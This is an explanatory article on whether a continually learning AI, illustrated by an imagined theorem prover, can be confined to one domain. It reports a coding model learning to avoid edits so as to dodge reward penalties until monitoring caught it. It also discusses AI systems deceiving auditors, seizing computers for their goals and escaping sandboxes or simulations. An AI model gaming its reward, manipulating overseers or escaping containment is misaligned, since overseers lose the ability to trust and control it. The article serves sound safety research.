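# Confining a continually learning AI system to one domain

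## What does it mean to confine a learning system to one domain?

In artificial intelligence (AI), a domain is the set of subjects or situations that a system's builders intend it to handle. Domain restriction is any measure meant to keep the system's inputs, knowledge, behaviour or aims within that set. A chess program needs no such measure because it can represent only chess positions. Restricting a system takes effort when it learns broadly useful methods from large amounts of data, and more effort if it keeps learning after people start using it.

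Suppose someone builds a system called the prover, which has learned only from formal mathematics and keeps learning from the problems people send it. Formal mathematics means statements and proofs written in a computer language such as Lean, where a small program called the kernel checks each step. A user sends a statement, the prover sends back a proof or a disproof, and the kernel accepts or rejects it. On the face of it, the prover is about as narrow as a powerful AI system could be.

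The prover is imaginary, but it closely resembles a real system called AlphaProof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes this Google DeepMind system, which solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. A neural network proposes tactics, which are short commands that each advance a proof by a step, and a search program tries them out in Lean. Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, then shifts the network towards the tactics that ended in verified proofs. AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal problems, which a version of Google's general-purpose model Gemini had translated from about one million problems in ordinary language. The prover's training data is more restricted, since AlphaProof's network was first trained on some 300 billion tokens (word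 fragments) of public code and mathematical text. But Hubert and colleagues assembled AlphaProof's problems themselves, whereas the prover learns from whatever strangers send it.

Even for mathematics, the edge of the domain is hard to draw. Researchers have used proof assistants, the family of programs that includes Lean, both to check the four-colour theorem and to verify CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C. It is unclear whether a theorem about a compiler counts as mathematics. *Cumulative Learning*, by Thórisson, Bieger and colleagues, raises the same difficulty with sport. It asks whether tennis against Roger Federer is a different task from tennis against Rafael Nadal, and whether doubles or squash is different again. It concludes that boundaries between domains in the real world are not explicit, so a learner gets no signal when it crosses one.

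### Training distribution, generalisation and distribution shift

A system's training distribution is the range of inputs it learned from and how often each kind occurred. If the builders gave the prover forty algebra problems for every geometry problem, that ratio is part of the training distribution. Generalisation is the application of what a system learned from its training inputs to other inputs. The prover generalises when it uses methods it learned from other theorems to prove a theorem about prime numbers that was not in its training data.

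Classical learning theory makes this idea precise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) sets out the theory, which starts from a probability distribution over pairs, here a statement and a right response to it. The question is how many examples a learner needs before the rule that does best on those examples comes close to the best available rule for the whole distribution. The resulting guarantee covers further draws from that same distribution. AlphaProof's results are consistent with this. Hubert and colleagues kept some problems from the Putnam undergraduate competition out of training, and the system solved 27.9% of them with two chip-minutes of search per problem and 39.4% with twelve chip-hours. The held-out problems came from even-numbered years, and the training set included problems from other years, so the held-out problems were new to the system but not very different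 from those it had trained on.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system learned from and those it now receives. Researchers distinguish several kinds, and the prover could encounter each of them. Its users may send a larger share of combinatorics problems than it was trained on, which changes the mix of inputs but not the right answer to any of them (covariate shift). They may send many more false statements, so that disproofs become the usual answer (label shift). Or a new release of Lean may rename a tactic, so that a proof that used to pass now fails (concept shift). Calling an input out-of-distribution does not by itself identify what changed, as *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

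Much of the shift comes from people. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, in simulated programming environments. The researchers found that the user was the hardest part to simulate, much harder than the computer. Similarly, the prover's builders can reproduce Lean exactly, but not the people who will decide what to send it.

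Inputs can shift away from the training data and still belong to the domain. A researcher who defines a new kind of algebraic object and wants a theorem about it is still asking for mathematics, though quite possibly mathematics far from anything in training. AlphaProof worked within a fixed library of concepts, and Hubert and colleagues regarded research mathematics, where the library grows, as a considerable further step. Builders who restricted the prover to its training distribution would therefore lose much of the use they wanted from it. If they restrict it to mathematics instead, they have to enforce a boundary that they can't read off the training data.

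### How a system can go on learning

Continual learning is learning that continues after a system's release, through context, stored memory or changes to its weights (the numbers in a network that training adjusts). The older literature calls it lifelong, perpetual, never-ending or online learning, though Thórisson and colleagues observe that these terms only partly overlap. In 2026 Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sorted the mechanisms into levels by where they store what is learned. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety* offers these levels as one possible set of milestones for the technology.

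A system's reply to an input x is a draw from a probability distribution p(· | z, x), where z is the system's internal state, which may include past inputs, memories and weights. In a frozen system, which carries nothing over from one use to the next, z keeps the value it had at release, so the probability of each reply to a given input is the same no matter who sends it or when. In a continually learning system, z changes with experience, so two users' different histories can lead to different replies to the same problem.

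A single request to Claude through Anthropic's programming interface is close to the frozen case. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless, which means the caller has to send the whole conversation every time. (An optional beta feature holds a conversation for a few minutes.) A frozen prover would handle its thousandth problem exactly as it would have handled that problem on the first day.

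When the caller resends the conversation, the same model learns within a session. Earlier turns sit in the context window, the text a model can take into account at once, and shape later replies. ChatGPT works this way within a chat. A user who explained an unusual notation to the prover could use it for the rest of the session, but the weights would not change, so the lesson would be lost when the session ended.

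Stored memory outlasts the session. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) that save what they learn to files and read those files in later sessions. Several agents can share a store, so what one agent learns in one user's session can be used in another's. The weights still do not change, and developers can read the files, trace an entry to the session it came from and roll back to an earlier version. A prover with such a memory might keep a file of useful lemmas, and perhaps notes on the kinds of proof each user prefers.

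When a system learns by changing its weights, there is no such file to open and read. Cursor, for example, retrains its Composer model on users' reactions. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, it collects billions of tokens of interaction, converts them into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the new version and releases it if the results are good. Pacchiardi and colleagues do not count a developer's ordinary new versions as continual learning, because these do not adapt continuously and autonomously to experience. Composer is a borderline case because the company tests and releases every version, but it seems to count because it keeps learning from use.

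AlphaProof is a more unusual case because some weights do change after the main training ends. For its hardest problems, it trains a specialist copy of its network, sometimes for days, on hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem. Each specialist starts afresh from the main network, whereas the prover, in its fullest form, keeps one lasting set of weights that it updates on everyone's problems.

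A system's replies can also influence what it learns from next. If the prover does well on graph theory, graph theorists will send it more problems, and the system will shift towards their subject without anyone choosing this. Partly because of such loops, Pacchiardi and colleagues want testers to track how a system changes over its whole lifetime instead of assessing its state at release.

### Four things "confined" can mean

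Suppose the builders say that the prover is confined to mathematics. They could mean that it receives only mathematical inputs, that it has knowledge only of mathematics, that it acts only within mathematics by returning proofs and doing nothing else, or that its aims are only mathematical. A system's aims here are the outcomes its choices reliably work towards, whether or not it has feelings. A system can be confined in one of these senses but not in another, though the senses are easy to confuse.

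Even if all the prover's inputs are mathematics, it can learn about things outside mathematics. For example, a shipping firm could send it thousands of valid Lean statements about shortest routes through a network, using the firm's own distances as the numbers. A prover that learns from these statements ends up with information about where the firm's ships go. An input can also come from outside mathematics without adding to what the system knows. If someone pastes a medical record into a frozen prover, it returns a syntax error and its knowledge doesn't change. But if the prover stores its inputs or trains on them, the record becomes part of what it knows.

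AlphaProof combines restricted behaviour with wider knowledge. Every step it takes in a proof is a Lean tactic, and Lean rejects invalid steps, but its network was trained on a large amount of code. A general-purpose model whose output is filtered to allow only Lean proofs would be an extreme case of this combination.

Narrow aims do not guarantee narrow behaviour either. A theorem prover whose only aim was to find proofs would find more of them with more computers. If it had a network connection and the skill to use it, taking over other machines would serve that aim.

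Narrow behaviour also doesn't guarantee narrow aims. AlphaProof loses one point for every tactic it applies, so its training favours short proofs, which is a mathematical preference. Composer's reward comes from how users respond. If AlphaProof had that kind of reward, its training would favour whichever valid proofs people reacted well to. A system may not adopt what its training rewards as an aim, but this training would push it towards an aim that concerns people. The kernel would still accept all the proofs, because they would be valid.

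### What a system can do and what it tends to do

The claim that the prover knows only mathematics is about capability, meaning what a system can do. Claims about its behaviour and aims are mostly about disposition, meaning what a system tends to do when it could act in several ways. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, but call disposition "propensity". In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but will make poor assignments because it has a bias about age or gender.

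Dispositions also need a different kind of measurement. In the standard model of capability, more skill always raises the chance of success, whereas a tendency can be too weak or too strong for the task. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore model the chance of success as

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

where θ is the strength of the tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of what the task tolerates, σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, a sets how sharp the limits are, and A scales the peak to 1. The result is a hill, high between l and u and low on either side. One tendency they measure is ultracrepidarianism, the habit of answering as if expert when one is not. A prover with too much of it would offer confident opinions on tax law, and one with too little would turn away sound theorems because they looked unfamiliar. Across six families of language models, capability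 and disposition together predicted behaviour better than either did alone.

Learning can change a model's disposition without changing its capabilities. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made to users' code, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Its rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Jackson and colleagues had not caught the change through monitoring and altered the reward. Presumably Composer could still edit code as well as before.

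The same could happen to the prover, even if its builders find in testing that it never strays from mathematics. It may gain new abilities from the next thousand problems, and what it tends to do may change even without them. If the builders froze the prover, its knowledge and dispositions would stay as they were in testing, and only its inputs could change. Thórisson and colleagues, by contrast, define a cumulative learner as one that must not be restricted to a single task or domain. Which of the four restrictions (on inputs, knowledge, behaviour or aims) can last in a system that keeps learning?

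## Why would anyone want a powerful AI that knows only one domain?

A prover that knows only mathematics is less useful than one that can also read a contract or advise a hospital, so its builders need a reason to restrict it. One reason is that deceiving people would be hard for a system that knows nothing about them. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued this in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), an essay urging more work on safe AI designs that don't use human models. A human model is a system's internal account of how people think, choose or judge.

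Much safety research had taken the opposite route, proposing that systems learn what people value from what they say, do and approve of, because human values are hard to write down. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that such a system learns how people evaluate things, which can differ from what they would want on reflection. Their example is a program that predicts, from a written description, whether people would approve of an outcome. The program could predict approval perfectly and still favour a bad outcome that sounds good.

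### The case against human models

Suppose engineers want an advanced AI system to design public transport for a new city. They test it on data from an invented city, then on stranger invented cities to see how it handles distribution shift. The designs look reasonable, and the system supports them with arguments and measurements. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that whether the engineers should trust the system depends partly on whether it has a human model. A system without one can make a design look good mainly by making it good, while a system that has one can also exploit what its judges tend to overlook.

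Bayes' rule shows how much this could matter. If G means that a design is good and L means that it looks good to the engineers, then

P(G | L) = P(L | G) P(G) / [P(L | G) P(G) + P(L | not G) P(not G)]

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all designs are good and the engineers approve 90% of the good ones. If they also approve 10% of the bad ones, an approved design has a 0.9 probability of being good. If a model of humans helps the system get 60% of its bad designs approved, that probability falls to 0.6.

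Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independence. Mutual information measures how much you can learn about one thing from another, and is zero when the two are independent. When a system models its judges, its outputs have more mutual information with the judges' procedure, so the audit is less independent. They compare the system to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject. As the student's marks rise, they become a worse guide to what the student knows.

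Leaving out human models does not remove the problem, because engineers who reject a strange design, fix the system and try again may end up with a version whose faults they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure toward hidden faults weaker, because it acts only between versions of the system. But continual learning could strengthen it, because frequent retraining like Composer's gives a fault that the tests miss many chances to grow.

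The kernel checks most of the prover's work, and knowledge of psychology would not help the prover get an invalid proof past it. The audit argument still applies to what the kernel does not check, such as whether a formal statement matches what the user meant.

Human models could also make programming mistakes more dangerous. If engineers trying to build a system for one limited task accidentally built one that pursued some objective without limit, Kumar and Garrabrant would prefer that objective to be about something abstract, such as solving puzzles. If it were about human preferences, a single reversed sign could make the system bring about what people least want. Even if the values were encoded correctly, outsiders could influence the system by threatening what it values. Their claim is mostly about severity. However likely a catastrophic bug is, they think the very worst outcomes are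 more likely if the system has learned about people.

A good psychological model of people would also help a system hide its activities, find loopholes that people have missed, or talk them into things. Kumar and Garrabrant think that a system that models people accurately is close in design to one that manipulates them.

Two years later, Garrabrant gave what he by then considered the strongest reason for concern. He thought that twenty years of work might enable researchers to tell whether a system was reasoning about physics or about people. But he saw no hope of telling whether a system reasoning about people was doing so to help them or to manipulate them. On this view, a ban on all reasoning about people is attractive because inspectors might be able to enforce it.

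Kumar and Garrabrant also raise two speculative worries. A detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer, and it might behave like an agent with its own aims inside the larger system. They expect human modelling to increase the second risk only slightly.

### What the restriction costs

The same essay describes the difficulties, with theorem proving as one example. Even if someone built a superb prover that knew nothing about people, it is unclear how anyone could use it to bring about a better future, since giving people access to a powerful system does not ensure that they achieve what they value.

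Someone also has to turn what people want into a problem that the system can accept. If a town wants a safer bridge, an engineer has to choose the loads, the materials and a definition of failure, and write them all into a Lean statement. If the engineer forgets the wind, the prover will return a valid proof, but it will only apply to a bridge in still air. Kumar and Garrabrant observe that explicit specifications usually leave out something people care about, which is one reason researchers turned to learning from people. They also find it hard to see how a machine could write correct specifications from vague requests without modelling the people making the requests.

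Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, made a similar objection to the essay in terms of information. An AI system could behave in a vast number of ways, and each bit of information about what people want halves the number that remain. Twenty bits would reduce a million possibilities to about one. The most useful systems would therefore be those that obtain and correctly interpret the most bits, and such systems would understand people well. This objection is strong for a personal assistant but weaker for the prover, because a formal statement already specifies everything a valid proof must satisfy.

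Some information about humans may reach the AI anyway, since even an abstract puzzle reveals something about whoever set it. Builders may also want to copy certain human ways of thinking because they work well, and doing so might bring in information about human preferences.

Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that builders should decide early whether using human models is a good idea, and then either model people very well or avoid it entirely. This decision is harder to carry out with a system that keeps learning, because the system could gradually acquire a human model without anyone choosing it.

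### STEM AI

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a version of this idea called STEM AI. The builders train a model purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They also use transparency tools, which are methods for inspecting what a network computes, to make sure that the model is not reasoning about anything outside its sandbox.

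Hubinger asks four questions about every proposal. Would people like a model that pursued the training objective (outer alignment)? Does training produce a model with that objective (inner alignment)? Could a team with a reasonable lead train the model without losing that lead? And would the finished system do the work people want from advanced AI?

STEM AI probably fails the first test. Hubinger expects the best possible solver of scientific problems, whatever its subject, to have subgoals that put it in conflict with people, such as acquiring more computers. The proposal could still work if training and inspection kept such a solver from emerging, and the absence of human models might make that easier.

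Even a successful sandbox might not be enough. Hubinger points out that a model that considers only what is inside the sandbox could create other models that consider what is outside it. Suppose a user gives the prover the mathematical task of constructing a short program that reproduces a long list of numbers as closely as possible. If the numbers record what shoppers bought each day, a good program may contain a crude model of shoppers, even though the prover never reasoned about shopping. Inspecting the prover would not reveal what the program contains.

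Hubinger sees two possible remedies. The builders could prevent the model from doing any optimisation of its own, meaning any internal search for the best way to reach an objective. Or they could make sure that all such optimisation is myopic, so that the model evaluates each output by a fixed standard, regardless of the output's later effects. The first remedy looks awkward for a theorem prover, because finding a proof is itself a kind of search. The second fits better, since the kernel supplies a fixed standard, but inspectors would have to confirm that the network was really applying it, and to repeat the check if the network kept learning.

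STEM AI also cannot help with alignment, the task of giving AI systems aims that people would endorse. Its safety comes from not reasoning about people, so it cannot reason about how to align other AI systems with them. Hubinger notes that none of the other ten proposals has this limitation. STEM AI would be a poor choice for developers who wanted their first powerful system to help make the second one safe. It could even make matters worse by producing technology that makes advanced AI easier to build but no more likely to be aligned.

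Progress on problems such as protein folding could cure major diseases and bring enormous economic gains. Hubinger thinks STEM AI might be a perfectly acceptable substitute for people who want advanced AI mainly for such benefits. Those economic gains could also pay for work on aligning more general systems.

### Can a system learn to reason without learning from people?

Garrabrant and Shah discussed the idea in a recorded conversation in February 2021. Garrabrant claimed that it may be possible to build a very capable system that only does something like physics, that such a system may be safer than one that models people, and that it may be enough to "save the world". He gave the last claim a small probability but thought the combination likely enough to deserve a lot of attention. Shah was somewhat more pessimistic about each claim.

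Shah accepted that narrow systems can sometimes do excellent science, citing AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. But he doubted that a system could be trained to reason well about science in general without human data. He thought the builders would need something like a rerun of evolution to discover good reasoning from scratch, when they could simply have the system learn it from people. Garrabrant was less sure that people have so much to teach. He suggested that builders could use what researchers already know about good decision-making, without having the system study how humans actually decide.

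Both routes carry risks, but Garrabrant thought they were different kinds of risk. A system that learns to reason on its own may do so in an alien way that its builders can't follow. One that learns from people may be easier to follow, but inspectors can no longer rely on the simple test of whether it is thinking about people at all.

They also disagreed about what determines how much a system models people. Shah proposed a scale from 0 to 10 and argued that a system's position on it depends mainly on its task, and much less on where its training feedback comes from. A physics system would sit low on the scale and a marketing system high, whether or not people trained them. Garrabrant replied that human oversight brings in information about people whatever the task. He had in mind methods such as iterated distillation and amplification, in which a person answers questions with a model's help,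 the model learns to imitate the result, and the cycle repeats.

The conversation narrowed this gap. Shah suggested distinguishing feedback on results, which can be fairly independent of people, from feedback on the process that produced them, which carries a good deal of information about whoever gives it. He guessed, using a number he said he had made up, that process feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten. It might add only about 1% to a sales system, which would already be full of such information. He said he had started with a stronger claim and had not appreciated this point.

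On this account, the kernel is a good source of training feedback for a system that should not learn about people, because it checks results and does not depend on anyone's taste. Training the prover on users' reactions as well would add information about people to a task that needs very little of it.

Shah still thought the approaches using human oversight were far more likely to succeed. He considered STEM AI the lower risk for a system somewhat more capable than people, because deceiving people successfully requires a model of them. He found it more frightening for a much more capable system. Such a system, if it had aims of its own, might seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world, including people, and it could do so very quickly. Garrabrant did not want to rely on such systems forever either. He was pessimistic about every available plan and wanted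 researchers to explore several.

### General and specialised systems in mathematics

Mathematics should suit a narrow system better than almost any other subject, because people can state the problems exactly and software can check the answers. If specialised systems were the best at mathematics, developers could restrict a system to it without losing much performance. AlphaProof's results at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad made that seem plausible.

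A year later OpenAI scored 35 points out of 42, a gold-medal result. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* attributes the result to a general-purpose reasoning model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems*, the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, under competition conditions and without tools. OpenAI's Alexander Wei credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and extra computation while answering, and said the company had not used narrow, task-specific methods.

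Specialised systems were still doing well at the end of 2025. A Chinese team's open model for mathematics scored 118 out of 120 in a North American university competition, according to *Нов математически ИИ впечатлява с резултати, по-високи от човешките*, a report by the Bulgarian broadcaster BNT. The company Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had solved a problem posed by Paul Erdős that had been open for more than thirty years. In Spektrum's *KI-Beweis*, Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website collecting Erdős's problems, was impressed but said that Aristotle had solved the easier of two versions, which was about as hard as a competition problem.

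The major results of 2026 came from general models. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős had conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. The model constructed arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for a fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. OpenAI described the model as general-purpose and not trained specifically for mathematics. In August the company released solutions to ten more open problems. Zvi recounts in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that these solutions came from an early version of OpenAI's next major model.

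OpenAI used a newer internal model for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports unprecedented performance on the company's benchmarks, "including mathematics", which suggests the model is general. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once, and they could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. In October the company published hundreds of further results from an internal frontier model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

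In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with an internal version of Claude, the company's general-purpose model. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances that went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics.

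Specialisation still helps, but developers now tend to add it on top of a general model. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems each in October. OpenAI's general model GPT-6 Astra solved seven by itself for $36. ProofCouncil, a program that organises the same model's work, solved nine for $1,888. Even AlphaProof relied on a general model, Gemini, to translate its training problems.

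A developer who only wants the best available system for mathematics will therefore choose a general model, and a team that restricts its system to mathematics will probably fall behind. That is a serious problem for STEM AI if developers are competing. But these results do not show that a system must know about other subjects to do mathematics well. None of them compares two systems with the same budget that differ only in the breadth of their training, and the general models may owe part of their lead to greater investment. They may also have trained on a great deal of mathematics. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI* reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called the company's training methods general, but he was describing the methods, not the mix of data.

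The main ideas of the unit distance proof came from algebraic number theory, which experts had not expected to bear on a question about points in a plane. Broad knowledge evidently helped, but it was knowledge of mathematics, which the prover could also have.

The agents' stored copy of the internet is a more obvious advantage over a sealed prover, though it may not be essential. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* cites Alpöge as saying that Claude Fable, a public model, reproduced about half of the ten August results within a day without internet access. But Fable had already learned from a great deal of human writing, and AlphaProof also started from human writing, so neither settles Shah's bet.

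Mathematical ability may also be fairly separate from other abilities. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that the kind of intelligence behind the Riemann proof may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. If so, a narrow system might eventually catch up in mathematics. Eric Drexler's proposal to separate broad learning from the narrow skills that people deploy might also recover some of the performance that a narrow system loses. But a model that is bad at planning weddings can still know a lot about people. Today's strongest mathematical models have already learned about people, so builders who want a prover with no model of humans cannot start from them.

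## Can one domain be sealed off from the rest of knowledge?

The most direct way to keep the prover from reasoning about people is to ensure it never learns about them. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, discussed this kind of limit in general. An epistemic exclusion stops an AI system from modelling some part of physical or mathematical reality, or lets it use only crude models there. If the system can change itself, it must also not want to model that part, or it might remove the limit. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to make such a limit last, and saw an obvious obstacle in the fact that most facts are linked to many others.

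Suppose you want an AI that predicts everything in the world very well except the contents of your basement. To predict your electricity bill and your next trip to the hardware shop, it has to account for whatever is running down there and the tools you already own. Yudkowsky expected many simple attempts to exclude the basement to leave the AI with something that is not technically a model of it but functions as one.

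The same thing happens inside mathematics. Yudkowsky asks how anyone could build a very good mathematician that never knew or cared whether 333 is prime. A child can settle the question by adding the digits, because a number is a multiple of 9 exactly when its digit sum is, and 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. The rule works because 10 and 100 are each one more than a multiple of 9:

333 = 3(99 + 1) + 3(9 + 1) + 3 = (297 + 27) + 9 = 324 + 9

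Both 324 and 9 are multiples of 9, so 333 is one too (it is 9 × 37) and is not prime.

To keep the prover from learning this, its builders would have to remove the digit-sum rule or stop the prover from applying it to 333. They would also have to block 3 × (100 + 10 + 1), an ordinary multiplication that equals 333. The prover could also find the answer indirectly, by testing every other number up to 340, finding 68 primes, and then reading in a table that there are 68 primes up to 340 altogether. Each restriction removes some arithmetic that the prover needs for other theorems. The basic axioms of arithmetic already imply the answer, so a prover that can use them freely can always work it out.

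Yudkowsky also conceded that a partial exclusion may be enough. Some imperfect level of ignorance might achieve the practical goal people have in keeping an AI from modeling humans in too much detail. A prover might be safe enough if it had worked out that somebody writes its problems but could not predict what would persuade them. Its builders would then need to know how much information about people reaches it, and whether the amount stays small.

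### What a problem reveals about its author

The links between 333 and the rest of arithmetic are logical, but no theorem implies facts about people, such as that humans have ten fingers or that a certain firm ships grain to Lagos. Such facts reach the prover through the choice of problems, which depends on what the people choosing them need, have studied or find interesting. This is leakage, meaning information about the world outside the domain that reaches the system through data inside it. Builders can delete the comments in a Lean file and replace its variable names with neutral ones, but they cannot delete the problem itself, which still reflects someone's choice.

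Mutual information, which Kumar and Garrabrant used to describe audits, also puts a number on leakage. If X is the problem that the prover receives and W is some fact about the world, then

I(X; W) = Σ p(x, w) log₂ [ p(x, w) / (p(x) p(w)) ]

where the sum runs over every combination of a problem x and a possible fact w. The unit is the bit, which is the amount of information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. When the problem and the fact are independent, p(x, w) equals p(x) p(w), so every logarithm is zero.

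Suppose half of the prover's users work at universities and half at shipping firms. Of the problems from firms, 80% are about networks, compared with 20% of the problems from universities. The four combinations then have probabilities 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, whereas each would be 0.25 if the subject of a problem had nothing to do with its sender. The mutual information is

I = 2 × 0.4 × log₂(0.4 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.25) ≈ 0.28 bits

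A single network problem raises the probability that the sender is a shipping firm from 50% to 80%. This gives the prover a little over a quarter of the information needed to identify the sender with certainty.

The leak grows if the prover remembers earlier problems. If users pick their problems independently, each network problem from the same user multiplies the odds that the user is a shipping firm by 4, and each other problem divides them by 4. After ten problems, eight of them about networks, the odds are 4⁶ to 1, or 4,096 to 1, whereas a frozen prover never gets past 80%.

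A prover that had never heard of firms would have learned only that its users fall into two groups with different habits. But even that is a small part of a model of people, and each further pattern in what they send could add to it.

### Inputs that aliens might have sent

The post *Side-channels*, by a safety researcher who writes as davidad, argues that builders can keep an AI from learning any particular facts about human psychology, virology or biochemistry if they meet two conditions. First, they must train it only on inputs that would be just as likely in another universe, where octopus minds made of organosilicon built the AI and atoms obey the Bohr model (an early and incorrect picture of the atom). Second, they must put the AI in a simple sandbox with error-correcting memory and no clock, network or source of randomness. The AI could use a clock, for example, to learn when its users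 sleep.

Bayes' rule explains why the first condition would work. For any input x,

P(our universe | x) / P(octopus universe | x) = [P(x | our universe) / P(x | octopus universe)] × P(our universe) / P(octopus universe)

If x is equally likely in both universes, the fraction in square brackets is 1, and the odds after seeing x are the same as before. Greater intelligence does not help because, by a theorem called the data-processing inequality, no computation on x can yield more information about the world than x already carries. Davidad did not think builders would meet either condition by default.

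Steven Byrnes, another safety researcher, objected that very little useful work could pass this test. Someone had suggested that the AI might be allowed to know about the human economy, but an octopus economy would be quite different, with a chemical industry that depended on other laws of physics and little use for our clothes underwater. Byrnes gave the example of designing faster computer chips, for which the AI would need to know in detail how today's chip factories work, which tools are available and what people want from a processor. It would probably also have to discuss the trade-offs with them in English. Byrnes thought a few extremely narrow parts of such work might pass, such as some self-contained optimisation problems. The person defending the idea accepted that the loss of performance might be a big concern but still wanted experiments on how much a boxed system could do.

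The prover should be the easiest case for this standard, but even it has trouble meeting it. A theorem about primes is also true in the octopus universe, but the standard requires that octopuses be equally likely to send it. AlphaProof's training problems fail because they derive from problems that people wrote. Builders could come closer by training the prover on a computer-generated list of every possible Lean statement, in order of length. Most of the statements would be pointless, and because people designed Lean's rules, the list would still carry some information about those designers, though not about things like shipping routes.

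No such trick works for problems from users. People send what they need proved, which depends on the world they live in. A prover that learns from its users therefore fails davidad's standard once the public can use it, however carefully its builders chose the original training data.

### Raising an AI in an invented world

In *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, Jake Cannell accepts that the AI will learn about minds, but wants to keep it from learning about modern technology and the people running it. The AI would grow up in a simbox (short for "simulation sandbox"), an artificial world with other intelligent agents. Developers would watch whether it helps those agents or dominates them. Simple simboxes could be text adventures run by a language model, and later ones could be large fantasy worlds where magic replaces technology.

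Cannell would seal the agents in by restricting what they know. They are born and die in the simulation, and they lack even the concepts of computing and simulation. If an agent is risky, little or nothing except its score would leave the simulation. Cannell argues that intelligence alone would not overcome the agents' ignorance. A von Neumann or an Einstein raised in a village around 400 BCE might at best have become another Pythagoras or Plato, and would more likely have become a farmer. Cannell worries more that the agents might invent a religion in which a god judges them after death. They would then have a selfish reason to behave well, so the test would measure little.

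*Blog post review* liked the idea but doubted that a simbox could be both realistic and secure. A simulated village might be enough to expose many kinds of psychopath, but developers would need a much larger society to see how an AI treats outsiders. A world with few resources might also make the AI less ambitious than it would be in ours. If the world appears to have vast resources, the AI may try to build planet-sized computers, which the simulation could not run. The reviewer was fairly confident that researchers could prevent escapes if they made that their top priority, but moderately worried about what would happen when they traded it off against other goals.

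Cannell replied that simulating the agents' minds would take most of the computation. Efficient training already runs many agents in parallel, with most of their weights shared, so a reasonable population would need little extra computation. The simulated physics could also treat minds as separate from matter, so that nobody inside could build a computer. The reviewer remained sceptical about the population. Another commenter questioned the assumption that limited hardware would restrict the AI's intelligence, since an AI that programs much better than people might get far more intelligence out of the same machines.

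People or language models would also have to write these worlds, and either could let modern ideas in. The seal is temporary in any case, because Cannell's simboxes are for testing designs, and a design that passes goes on to learn in the real world. The prover's builders want a restriction that still holds after release.

### How much can a system infer from a little data?

A small leak matters more if the system is very good at using it. Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) argues that people greatly underestimate how much a superior intelligence could learn from so little information. In the story, the average human IQ is 140, and the stars start to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. The first message is 4,194,304 bits long and takes about a month and a half to arrive. People work out that it is a grid, and then that the grid may be a projection of objects in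 five-dimensional space. As more grids arrive over the decades, they work out how those objects move. The senders turn out to be slow-witted aliens who are running our universe as a simulation. Humanity learns their psychology, gets access to their internet and takes control before the aliens suspect anything.

Yudkowsky applies this to real AI, claiming that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory. He accepts that one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and that a bit gives no information about a quantity it has no correlation with. But these limits are far above anything human scientists have achieved.

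A computational physicist who writes as titotal argued that the claim about the apple is wrong or at least misleading. An observer can learn a great deal from the first few frames, including that there are solid objects and that they move in three dimensions. Later frames quickly become less informative, and the twenty-first frame of a falling apple adds little to the first twenty. Several theories also fit the same frames. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything with a constant force. Two apples falling side by side look like evidence against Newton, because they do not visibly move towards each other. The force between them is a few trillionths of a newton, billions of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze. To measure such forces, Henry Cavendish built a special apparatus with a 160-kilogram ball and shielded it from draughts.

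As a last argument, titotal revealed that the essay's pictures of an apple and of grass were computer graphics. The programs that made them contained no theory of gravity to discover.

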